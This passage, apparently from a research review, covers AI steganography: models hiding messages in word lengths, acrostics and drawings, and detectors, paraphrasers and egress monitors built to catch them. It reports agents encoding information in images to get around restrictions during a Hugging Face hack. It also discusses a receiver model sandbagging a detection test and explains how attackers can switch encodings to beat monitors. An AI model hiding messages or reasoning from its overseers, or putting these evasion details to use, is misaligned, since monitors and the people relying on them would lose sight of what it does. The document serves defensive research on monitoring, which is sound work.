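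| First characters of words, read as Base64 | 14 |
| First letters of words, after the fixed substitution | 187 |

Gemini wrote 675 of the 706. The program found messages in 42.8% of Gemini's texts with the original list, the lowest share of the three models, and in 71.0% with the longer list, the highest share. The other two models' shares barely changed. An evaluator using the original list would have ranked Gemini as the least able of the three to hide messages.

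A long enough list of methods could find a phrase by accident. Tailor and colleagues therefore searched 1,500 of the texts, each for a phrase that belonged to a different text, and found no matches. At 95% confidence, the rate of accidental matches is below about 0.2%, so accidents could account for at most about 14 of the 706 messages. The researchers built the list by looking at these texts, so the control doesn't show how well the list would work on new ones.

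A defender who doesn't know the phrase can run the same extraction methods and look for readable results. If the extracted bits were random, eight bytes in a row would all be lowercase letters or spaces about once in 65 million tries. A text of 100 words allows 74 tries, counting both ways of assigning 0 and 1 to odd and even lengths, so about one such text in a million would contain a readable run by chance. Real word lengths are not quite random, so a defender would have to measure the rate of chance runs on clean text. The search would miss an encrypted payload or a password made of random symbols, because neither is readable.

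### When the program and the reader disagree

Of the 168 messages that the program found and the models missed, 110 were in forms on the original list. It was much more common for the models to find a message that the program missed. In 946 of the 4,821 texts that the models read correctly, the phrase did not appear openly and the program could not find it.

Roughly 290 of these 946 texts followed one of the sentence rules, for which the program required every letter to be in the right place, but a reader can often guess a phrase with a letter missing. Under the simpler sentence rule, only 210 of GPT-5.4-mini's 400 texts began with a full set of correct letters, but the model placed 78% of the letters correctly on average. The remaining texts may contain encodings that are not on the list, or partial clues from which a model guessed the rest. A failed search rules out only the methods on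 the list, so a defender should publish the list with the result.

A model's failure to decode a text is also weak evidence that the text contains no message. Tailor and colleagues gave all three models the binary rule and the same 158 texts with messages encoded in odd and even word lengths. Gemini, which had written 153 of the texts, decoded 157. GPT-5.4-mini decoded 19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 decoded only one.

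The weaker readers, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude, had trouble with the letter counts. Even with exact instructions for extracting the bits, neither got the full bit string right for any of 12 texts encoded this way. When the researchers supplied the correct bits, GPT-5.4-mini reconstructed all 12 messages and Claude reconstructed 11. A program can count letters easily, so a defender who uses a model to look for messages should let it run code.

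Tests with English phrases may also overstate how well a model would read a random password, because the model can use its knowledge of English to correct apparent mistakes. Gemini usually returned the old message after a one-letter edit, but when the edit replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It was evidently reading the text and then correcting what looked like mistakes. It returned "media molds us" from a text that spelled "meeia molds us", but it followed a change from "virtual care here" to "virtual case here", where both versions are ordinary English.

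### What current models choose

In their test with drawings, Kezin and colleagues let Claude Fable 5.1 choose the whole encoding. Fable, running at its maximum reasoning effort, gave each letter its own visual element. Besides height, it used features such as the tilt of objects and their fill colors. In 23 drawings it chose the same scene, a night skyline with one building per letter and a moon and stars that encoded nothing.

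In another drawing, the heights of the stars over a lake spelled "The monster acts on the moonshine module". *Anthropic's AI Hid a Secret Message in the Stars* (Dellinger, 2026) gives the rule. A star 30 steps below the top is a space, and every five steps further down is the next letter, so 35 is A and 40 is B. The first four stars would then be at 130, 70, 55 and 30, which spells "THE" and a space.

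A new Fable session read 39 of the 50 drawings, and GPT-6 Astra read 44. Both saw only the finished image, not the code that drew it, and could use Python to measure the image. With 50 drawings, the difference is too small to show that Astra is the better reader.

Both models were told to look for a message, which seems to matter. Dellinger reports that one user had to give the models leading prompts before they found the message in the stars. A model that screens images for other problems could therefore miss a message that it could read if told to look for one.

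Astra preferred Morse code and acrostics when it hid messages itself. Encoding messages in word lengths, as Gemini did, was much rarer in texts by the other two models. Patterns found in one model's texts may therefore be a poor guide to another's, and defenders would need to collect examples from each model they use.

These abilities are recent. *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, 2025) found that the models of the time could not hide even short messages from a monitor without extra help, such as a private scratchpad and an encoding agreed in advance. With such help, they succeeded, whereas Fable and Astra had no agreed encoding.

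Models have also started hiding information outside such tests. According to Dellinger, during the 2026 hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents encoded information in images to get around restrictions. This is more worrying than the drawings, because there the researchers had asked for a hidden message.

### The steganographic gap

A useful hidden message should help a reader who can decode it do better at some task than one who can't. Anwar and colleagues use this difference to detect hidden messages without knowing the encoding or what normal text looks like. They give a suspicious text to a *receiver*, which can decode any hidden message, and to a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the encoding. If the text improves the receiver's answers more than the sentinel's, it may contain something that only the receiver can use.

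They measure the improvement with generalised V-information, which extends the predictive V-information of Xu and colleagues from log probabilities to any score:

$$I^u_{\mathcal V}(Z \to Y \mid X) = U^u_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X, Z) - U^u_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

$X$ is a question, $Y$ is the correct answer and $Z$ is the suspicious text. The function $u$ scores an answer, for example with 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. $U$ is the highest average score that a reader with abilities $\mathcal{V}$ can reach, with the text in the first term and without it in the second. The *steganographic gap* is the difference between the two readers' improvements:

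$$\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$$

Dividing by the receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap:

$$\widetilde{\Delta} = \frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}} = 1 - \frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

Suppose both readers answer 50% of questions correctly without the text. With the text, the receiver answers 80% correctly and the sentinel 60%. The improvements are 30 and 10 percentage points, so the gap is 20 points. The normalised gap is 20/30, or 0.67, which means that two thirds of the receiver's benefit from the text is unavailable to the sentinel.

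The method depends on what readers do with the text, so it can in principle detect even an encoding that leaves every token's probability unchanged. But the defender needs a receiver that can decode the message. When a model devises an encoding for its own use, that model can serve as the receiver. A trojan model may be unable to read back what it wrote, since its payload is meant for an attacker.

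The defender must also be able to show the text to both readers safely, and the text's effect has to appear during the test. If a hidden message contains an instruction for a model to behave differently next month, the gap between the two readers could be zero today.

### Testing the gap on known encodings

Anwar and colleagues mostly studied chains of thought, the text that a model writes while working toward an answer. The concern is that a model could encode part of this reasoning so that people checking it would not understand it. The same model would then be both the sender and the receiver of the hidden message.

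In the simplest experiment, the researchers encoded the text themselves. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B wrote out its reasoning for school math problems, multiple-choice questions and puzzles about coin flips. The same model then acted as the receiver and saw the original reasoning. The sentinel saw a version in which some words were in Rot13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. Both had to answer without further reasoning. When the sentinel was another copy of the same model, the normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with no encoded words to 1 with every word encoded. The measure therefore behaves as it should, but the receiver didn't have to decode anything because it always saw plain text.

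The next experiment used models that had learned code words. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues, 2025) had shown that a model penalized for using certain strings in its reasoning will substitute others and keep solving the task the same way. Anwar and colleagues trained three models on the coin-flip puzzle. One reasoned normally, one wrote "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails, and one could also write "East" for heads and "West" for tails.

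| Receiver | Sentinel | Code words the sentinel hasn't learned | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four code words | No code words | 4 | 0.92 |
| Two code words | No code words | 2 | 0.70 |
| Four code words | Two code words | 2 | 0.29 |
| No code words | No code words | 0 | 0.01 |

When the sentinel had learned two of the four code words, the text improved its accuracy by 37 points, compared with 52 for the receiver, which gives a gap of (52 − 37)/52 = 0.29. Another sentinel had learned neither word of a two-word code. It also lacked two words, but its gap was more than twice as large. A model that has learned that "Sun" means heads can presumably infer the meaning of "East" from the context. Counting the unknown code words therefore can't replace testing the sentinel.

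A third experiment came closer to a real attack. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 2,000 to 6,000 examples of reasoning in a cipher that substitutes pairs of letters. The model then had to write a program with a backdoor activated by a secret input. The two readers had to find this input from the encoded reasoning, and the researchers excluded cases where it appeared in plain text. For every sentinel they tried, the gap grew with the amount of fine-tuning.

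The result can depend on which question the readers are asked. Rot13 leaves digits unchanged, so when the readers had to solve the original problem from encoded reasoning, the gap stayed near zero. But when they had to tell whether a text contained a remark the researchers had inserted, such as "I am in evaluation mode", the gap rose sharply as the researchers encoded more words. A defender who asked only for the solutions would have missed the encoding. Anwar and colleagues recommend a set of questions based on specific threats. A bank worried about passwords, for example, could ask both readers for the password in the prompt.

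A defender can also use the gap to judge attempts to make a text readable. Anwar and colleagues made sentinels think longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever they would have stopped. The gap shrank, and the sentinels more often worked out explicitly that "Sun" meant heads and "Moon" meant tails. The researchers also trained a small model to reduce the gap by paraphrasing the reasoning, and penalized it whenever the receiver's answer changed. The paraphrases nearly eliminated the gap by making the text more useful to the sentinel without making it less useful to the receiver. An ordinary paraphrase might have destroyed the message without revealing its contents to the defender.

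### Finding a sentinel that is equally able but uninformed

The gap is easy to interpret only if the two readers differ only in their knowledge of the encoding. The experiments of Tailor and colleagues show how misleading it could otherwise be. All three of their models had the same rule when they read the 158 texts with messages in word lengths. If none could have guessed the phrases without the texts, the normalised gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4-mini would be 1 − 19/157, or 0.88. This is nearly as high as the gap for the coin-flip sentinel that had learned no code words, but much of it comes from GPT-5.4-mini's trouble counting letters.

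A weaker sentinel can also make the gap negative. In the Rot13 experiment, Anwar and colleagues got negative gaps when they used a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as the sentinel and few words were encoded. The small model's accuracy without the text was lower, which left more room for the text to improve it.

The same thing happened with models of equal size. Anwar and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize loan applications and then predict the decision from its own summary. In the data, lenders always rejected English applicants and accepted Welsh ones. Training rewarded a negative tone for English applicants and a positive tone for Welsh ones, but penalized any mention of nationality. The trained model was the receiver, and its base model was the sentinel.

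With the summary, both models predicted about 88% of decisions correctly, but the normalised gap was −1.00. The receiver had improved by 11 points, so the sentinel must have improved by about 22. Accuracy without the summary must therefore have been about 77% for the receiver and 66% for the sentinel. The negative gap came entirely from these different starting points, so anyone who reports a gap should give all four accuracies.

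Neither model could predict the applicant's nationality any better with the summary than without it, even though training had tied the tone to nationality, so the gap for that question was zero. Anwar and colleagues do not count the tone as steganography, because any capable model can use it to predict the decision. But the result also shows that a text can carry information that neither model extracts, and the gap cannot detect information that the receiver fails to use.

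A sentinel may also be able to decode more than the defender expects. Models trained on similar text may invent similar encodings, and Astra read more of Fable's drawings than Fable did. If neither could guess the messages without the images, the normalised gap with Astra as sentinel would be 1 − 44/39, or about −0.13. By this measure the drawings hid nothing, although a person glancing at a drawing of a night skyline would see only buildings. When the purpose is to keep a model's reasoning readable to people, Anwar and colleagues suggest using human readers as the sentinel, or models that approximate their understanding.

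Choosing the most capable model available does not solve the problem. In the cipher experiment, sentinels based on GPT-4.1 showed smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. The receiver was a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, and Anwar and colleagues suggest that the GPT-4.1 sentinels could partly decode its cipher because they had similar tendencies. They also suggest that stricter safeguards in the newer models might explain the difference, in which case GPT-5 may have been less willing to answer rather than less able to decode the cipher.

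They recommend comparing several sentinels of different abilities. A gap that persists with very capable sentinels is stronger evidence of a hidden message. A defender could also measure the gap on texts that almost certainly carry no message, such as articles by human writers. If the receiver gains 15 points more than the sentinel from these clean texts, a gap of 20 on the suspicious texts is much weaker evidence. The clean texts should resemble the suspicious ones in subject and difficulty, so the method still partly needs the normal reference it was supposed to avoid.

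Measuring the gap also takes a lot of data, because it combines four measured accuracies. With 200 questions for each accuracy and independent errors, the 20-point gap in the example has a 95% margin of error of about 13 points. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about 6 points. Asking both readers the same questions, with and without the text, would probably reduce it. Normalised gaps need even more care when the receiver gains little. If the receiver improves by two points and the other reader by one, the normalised gap is 0.5, but both improvements could easily be noise.

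Finally, the receiver might deliberately do badly. If it improved by only 10 points instead of 30 in the example, the gap would disappear. Anwar and colleagues argue that this would be difficult, because a model that ignored the text would look suspicious. It would have to match the sentinel's performance, and the defender can keep the sentinel's identity secret or use several sentinels. Nobody has shown how well these precautions work against a model that is trying to pass the test.

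### Tests that train a model on the text

A defender can compare a model trained on the suspicious text with one trained on a paraphrase, which avoids having to choose a sentinel. Anthropic has used this approach to look for encoded reasoning that a model might have learned during reinforcement learning. As Anwar and colleagues describe it, the developer has another model paraphrase the trained model's reasoning, then fine-tunes one copy of the base model on the original texts and another on the paraphrases. If the copy trained on the originals performs better, their exact wording may have carried something useful that the paraphrases lost.

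Either result can be misleading. A paraphrase might drop an ordinary step of the argument, making the originals look better even if they contain no hidden content. A real encoding could also go undetected if it survives paraphrasing and benefits both copies equally, or if the base model fails to learn it from the available examples. Anwar and colleagues consider their measure easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on paraphrasing or on the base model learning the encoding, though it does depend on the sentinel.

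A defender may want to know whether a model is capable of encoded reasoning before it has produced any. Shiromani addressed this question in *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects* (December 2026). In transfer learning, training on one task changes performance on another. Such a change can reveal an ability that the two tasks share, without the defender having to catch the model using it. But extra training can also improve a model generally, so any such test needs a comparison model given the same amount of training on an unrelated task. A positive result would show only that the model can encode its reasoning, so the defender would still need other evidence that it does.

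Encoding reasoning is harder than hiding a finished message, because the encoded text has to help the model reach its answer. *NEST* (February 2026) found that frontier models could manage only the simplest forms, such as acrostics, in toy counting tasks. It concluded that agents did not yet need monitoring for steganography, but that testing should continue because the ability was improving. The drawings and the Hugging Face incident weaken the case for delaying such monitoring, at least for hidden messages.

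Newer models may not need to write such reasoning down. Eam and Skye (2026), in *What Did Astra See?*, gave GPT-6 Astra a text file with the 45,000 color values of a small image, without its dimensions or any hint of what it showed. They allowed it only the tools needed to read the file. Astra's best guess was a playing card, probably the jack of spades, which was correct. It gave the same answer when they changed the image's width from 100 pixels to 94. The test used a single, familiar card, but Astra identified it from a list of numbers without a program to draw it. To the extent that a model can do this kind of work in its activations, the text contains no encoded reasoning for a search or a sentinel to find.

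## Setting an alarm threshold and acting on it

If few texts carry a payload, most of a detector's alarms will be false. Suppose a detector catches 50% of payload-carrying texts and flags 0.96% of clean ones, and 1 text in 10,000 carries a payload. In a million texts, the detector will flag 50 of the 100 that carry a payload and about 9,600 clean ones, so only about 1 alarm in 190 will be correct.

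In general, if a share $\pi$ of texts carry a payload, and the detector flags a share $t$ of those and a share $f$ of clean texts, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The same detector can be useful or nearly useless depending on $\pi$:

| Texts that carry a payload | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 85% |
| 1 in 100 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
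| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% |

Catching every payload would only double the last figure. If 1 in 10,000 texts carries a payload, the defender would have to cut the false-positive rate to 0.005% for half the alarms to be correct. To show that a detector meets that rate, the defender would have to run it on about 60,000 clean texts without a false alarm.

The rates in this example come from StegoGuard-LM, a test that Dimgba and Williams published in November 2026. They cite Stefan Axelsson, who made the same point in 2000 about alarms for computer break-ins. Their false-alarm rate of 0.96% comes from one false alarm in 104 clean texts, so the true rate could be from 0.02% to 5%. The share of alarms that are correct could therefore be from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 6.

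### Flagging, rewriting or withdrawing

How many false alarms a defender can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person checks each flagged text, false alarms take up that person's time. At 1 in 10,000, they would read about 190 texts for every real payload, and they might not recognize a payload that consists of a few ordinary synonyms. Rewriting flagged texts automatically needs no reviewer, but every false alarm then changes a legitimate text.

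Withdrawing a model makes sense when the model is the source of the leak, as with a trojan. It does little against someone who controls the sampling, because that person can also hide messages in the replacement model's outputs.

A false alarm about a model is harmful, but the defender can collect much better evidence about a model than about a single text. If a trojan hid a payload in every output, the detector would flag about 50 of 100 outputs at the rates above, compared with about one from a clean model. A clean model would produce ten or more alarms in fewer than one in ten million such tests. This assumes that the alarms are independent and that the 0.96% false-alarm rate applies to the suspect model, though harmless fine-tuning could raise it. The defender can also test a whole model with activation probes, though these may miss a trojan adapted to them.

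Instead of withdrawing the model, the company can retrain it. Further training on clean examples erased the channel in the TrojanStego models, but those models had not been trained to retain the channel through retraining, so switching to a clean copy of the base model is safer if the company can identify one. Neither remedy affects text that is already public, so the company should also change any passwords the model has seen.

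### The StegoGuard-LM test

Dimgba and Williams wanted to follow hidden messages all the way from the sender, through a detector and a rewriter, to the receiver. They generated 160 clean responses with two 7-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. The responses covered ten topics and were about 64 or 256 tokens long. The researchers then hid payloads in them with three encodings:

- *Token rank.* The sender picks each token from the model's eight most likely candidates, and its rank carries one bit.
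- *Synonyms.* One to four words switch between agreed alternatives, such as "crucial" and "important", and each carries one bit.
- *Unicode.* Invisible characters before the final punctuation mark carry eight bits. This was a control, since a simple program can find and remove them.

They kept only texts that the receiver could decode perfectly. The synonym encoding didn't work for 52 responses because they contained no suitable word. The main comparison uses the 104 responses that worked with all three encodings, for a total of 416 texts including the clean versions.

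The detector combines 17 features in a logistic regression. Ten describe the probabilities that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, assign to the tokens, and how much those probabilities vary. Five more compare the two models' scores. The last two measure whether the response addresses the prompt and how similar it is to a paraphrase of itself. A separate scanner looks for invisible characters. Dimgba and Williams trained ten versions of the detector, each without one of the topics, and tested each on the omitted topic.

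They set a strict threshold that aimed to flag 1% of clean texts:

| Encoding | AUROC | Caught at the strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Token rank | 0.986 | 51 of 104 |
| Synonyms | 0.725 | 1 of 104 |
| Unicode | 1.000 | 104 of 104 |
| All three | 0.904 | 156 of 312 |

The overall AUROC of 0.904 is the average of the AUROCs for the three encodings, because each encoding has the same number of texts and is compared with the same clean texts. The easy Unicode control raises this average, so the overall AUROC is high even though the detector does poorly on synonyms.

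The 50% catch rate has the same problem, because two thirds of the caught texts were Unicode controls. The detector caught only 25% of the texts that used the two word-based encodings. At that rate, if 1 text in 10,000 carried a payload, about 1 alarm in 385 would be a true positive.

The strict alarm was useless for synonyms, flagging one of 104 payload-carrying texts and one of 104 clean texts. The AUROC of 0.725 is well above chance, but a strict threshold flags only the most extreme scores, which the synonym texts rarely had.

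Token rank scored high partly because the encoding was crude. One published example contains "pro Crastination" and "schedulING". The result is therefore weak evidence of how well token rank would detect encodings that preserve the model's probabilities. The seven features that do not measure probability directly raised the AUROC only from 0.891 to 0.897 before the scanner's results were added.

### When rewriting waits for an alarm

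To destroy the payloads, Dimgba and Williams had Gemma 2 2B paraphrase the texts. For Unicode payloads, a program removed the invisible characters instead. They compared rewriting every text with rewriting only after an alarm, using both the strict threshold and a looser one.

| | Always rewrite | Looser threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-rank payloads destroyed | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 51 of 104 |
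| Synonym payloads destroyed | 103 of 104 | 72 of 104 | 1 of 104 |
| Unicode payloads destroyed | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| Clean responses altered | 104 of 104 | 35 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

Every column used the same rewriter, but the number of synonym payloads it destroyed fell from 103 to one. A better rewriter would not have changed this, because the other 103 texts never reached it.

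At the looser threshold, rewriting the flagged texts destroyed 69% of synonym payloads but also altered 34% of clean responses (35 responses). Rewriting a random 69% of all texts would have destroyed about as many of these payloads and altered about 72 clean responses. The detector therefore halved the unnecessary rewriting, which is useful but much less precise than you might expect from an AUROC of 0.904.

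Counting destroyed messages also doesn't measure how much information each one carries. At the strict threshold, 53 token-rank payloads got through with at least 56 bits each, or about 3,000 bits in total. The 103 surviving synonym payloads carried at most 412 bits in total. The detector was better at catching token-rank payloads, but they still leaked at least seven times as much information as the synonym payloads.

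The harm to clean text is harder to judge. In a later experiment, the looser threshold caused 16 of 48 clean responses to be rewritten. The average similarity between the original and final texts was 0.960 out of 1 for the rewritten responses, and 0.987 with the 32 unchanged responses included. The same small model rewrote the responses and measured the similarity, and no person checked the results.

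A rewrite can also change the content of a response and still get a high similarity score. One rewrite changed the advice for graduate students from balancing academic work and personal life to taking breaks. This hardly matters in study advice, but a similar change to a contract or a dose of medicine could be serious.

### An attacker who switches encodings

Dimgba and Williams also tested what happens when an attacker can adapt to the defense. They used 48 responses and the looser threshold, with the ten versions of the detector voting on each text. Half the attempts began with the token-rank encoding and half with the synonym encoding. They compared three attackers, each of which learned after each of four rounds whether the receiver had recovered the whole message. The first always repeated its initial attempt. After a failure, the second tried a different variant of the same encoding,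 and the third switched to the other encoding.

The table gives the total number of bits delivered in complete messages across all 48 responses:

| Attacker | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the first attempt | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Tries variants of one encoding | 10 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
| Switches encodings | 10 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Every token-rank message failed in the first round, so the third attacker switched all 24 to synonyms, and some got through. The attacker only had to find the existing encoding that the defense handled worst.

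However, the evidence for this gain is weak. By the fourth round, switching did better than repeating in six of the 48 responses and made no difference in the rest. The p-value was 0.03 before correcting for the 27 such comparisons and 0.13 after. The attacker also resent the same messages in later rounds, so 19 bits in each of three rounds does not add up to 57 bits of new information.

In one published example, changing "crucial" to "important" hid one bit in advice to graduate students. All ten versions of the detector flagged the altered text, but nine of them had also flagged the clean original, so their alarms had little to do with the payload.

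The researchers also tried random rewriting, an idea from network security, where defenders vary their filters so that attackers cannot adapt to them. It gave no clear advantage over fixed rewriting. The attacker who switched encodings delivered 20 bits in the last round under random rewriting and 19 under fixed rewriting. Randomness may help a persistent attacker, because a message that fails once might survive the next attempt. When Dimgba and Williams rewrote each of the 104 synonym texts three times at random, seven payloads survived at least once.

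These results come from a small pilot. The models that wrote the texts date from 2023 and 2024, and the detection and rewriting models were smaller than those. In the four-round test, nine of the ten detector versions had seen each original response in training. The attacker could choose only from a fixed catalogue, which contained only one synonym variant for 28 of the 48 responses. An attacker who could learn or devise new encodings would probably do better. *Hidden in Plain Text*, for example, found that models trained under monitoring and paraphrasing could sometimes keep exchanging hidden messages. A defender with current models might also do better.

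### How much rewriting removes

Early evidence for rewriting was encouraging. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, Roger and Greenblatt (2023) hid random messages in the answers of GPT-4 and other models, then had GPT-3.5 paraphrase the answers. In almost every case, an average of fewer than 2 bits per answer survived, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Paraphrasing reduced the quality score of answers to open-ended requests by 8%, but had little effect on answers to math problems.

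Three bits per kilobyte is too little to steal a large document, but a four-letter password (18.8 bits) would fit in about 6 kilobytes, or roughly 1,000 words. The average may also hide complete leaks. Some messages in this study were 30 bits long, enough to hold a whole password. By Roger and Greenblatt's formula, an average of 2 bits would mean that about 1 in 12 of these messages arrived intact.

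Roger and Greenblatt used a weaker model as the paraphraser because a stronger one might detect the hidden message and preserve it. But a weak paraphraser may not be able to identify what it can safely change. For example, it may be unable to determine whether two steps in a program can be swapped, or to replace an unusual example with another that makes the same point. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalizing the original model for text that is hard to paraphrase.

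Anwar and colleagues later tested paraphrasing on six hidden signals, two encoded in formatting, two in wording and two in meaning. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly revealed the applicant's nationality, and to recover the nationality from those summaries. A mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the six signals. An aggressive one weakened all four signals in formatting and wording but hardly affected the two in meaning, as one would expect, since a good paraphrase preserves meaning.

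The aggressive paraphraser also damaged between 12% and 24% of the summaries, depending on the encoding. In one case, it changed annual expenses of $18,742 to monthly expenses of the same amount. When the researchers used it on summaries without a hidden signal, a model that predicted loan decisions from the summaries became more likely to approve applications, apparently because the paraphraser had made unfavorable details vaguer.

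A large fall in the receiver's accuracy doesn't always mean that the signal is gone. For one of the wording encodings, accuracy fell from 100% to 38%, apparently the defense's best result, but there were only two possible answers, so a receiver who reversed every answer would have been right 62% of the time. An attacker who noticed this could change how the receiver reads the text.

Each of these summaries carried only one bit, but a trojan model may repeat a whole secret several times in one output. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), the receiver still got 97.6% of Llama's bits right after skipping the first 32, and 95.8% after skipping the first 64. Rewriting only the opening of a text would therefore leave later copies of the secret intact.

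Rewriting every output is reasonable when the exact wording and details don't matter much. When they do, the defender needs a more precise detector or a way to limit leaks without rewriting.

### Counting the bits that get through

Some defenders try to limit how much information can leave, whether or not they can identify the texts that carry it. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that send messages. Metere's company, Enclawed, makes the monitor.

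Every outgoing text passes through a single checkpoint with up to ten stages. The first removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters and puts structured data in a standard order. Later stages look for passwords and random-looking strings, standardize spacing and punctuation, and replace synonyms with a single standard word. The last stages control when and how often messages leave, since an agent can also hide bits in the timing.

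The monitor also keeps a budget of hidden bits for each destination, which refills at a fixed rate. A string of $n$ characters in Base64 could carry up to $6n$ bits, so a 40-character string uses 240 bits of the budget. When the budget runs out, the monitor delays or blocks further suspicious messages.

To test the monitor, Metere hid random bits in messages, passed them through the checkpoint and tried to decode what came out. The *residual capacity* is the mutual information between the hidden bits and the decoded ones. Random luck in a small sample makes mutual information look too high, so Metere subtracts a standard correction:

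$$\hat{I} = \max\left(0,\ I_{\text{sample}} - \frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of bits tested, and $r$ and $c$ are the numbers of possible values for the hidden and decoded bits, normally two each. Without this correction, a receiver who guessed 52% of bits correctly by luck would seem to have received about 0.001 bits of information per hidden bit. But the correction can also erase a real leak, since a receiver with a true accuracy of 51.5% would typically score zero on 1,000 test bits. An attacker could exploit such a small edge only by collecting thousands of outputs with the same secret.

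With the default settings, the monitor reduced capacity by 60.2% on average. Like StegoGuard-LM's pooled AUROC, this average combines very different results. Of the nine encodings with published default results, the monitor completely blocked five and had no effect on the other four, including synonyms. It logged those four but let the messages through, because the stages that might damage legitimate text only record what they find unless someone activates them. With every stage active, residual capacity was zero for all the text encodings.

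A residual capacity of zero means only that the tested receiver learned nothing. Another receiver might still find a signal, as with the reversed answers in the loan experiment. The synonym stage can standardize only the word choices covered by its fixed rules. A more flexible stage has a language model rephrase the whole message, but Metere left it out of the benchmark because its output varies and it needs a live model. If that model is unavailable, the monitor sends the text unchanged.

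The published test results also don't include a false-alarm rate for ordinary messages. The monitor logged every payload-carrying message in the main text benchmark, but this doesn't show that it can distinguish them from ordinary messages, because a program that logged every message would get the same result.

In everyday use, the monitor cannot measure mutual information, because nobody knows which bits an attacker has hidden, so it has to estimate how much each message could carry. This works for Base64, but fluent text can carry a payload without looking random. Roger and Greenblatt calculated that a typical Llama 2 answer of about 1,300 characters had 783 bits of entropy. An ideal encoding could use nearly all of this, enough for about 41 four-letter passwords, without changing the model's word probabilities. If the monitor counted this capacity, a single ordinary answer would exceed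 almost any strict limit on hidden information, but ignoring it would leave the attacker's payload uncounted.
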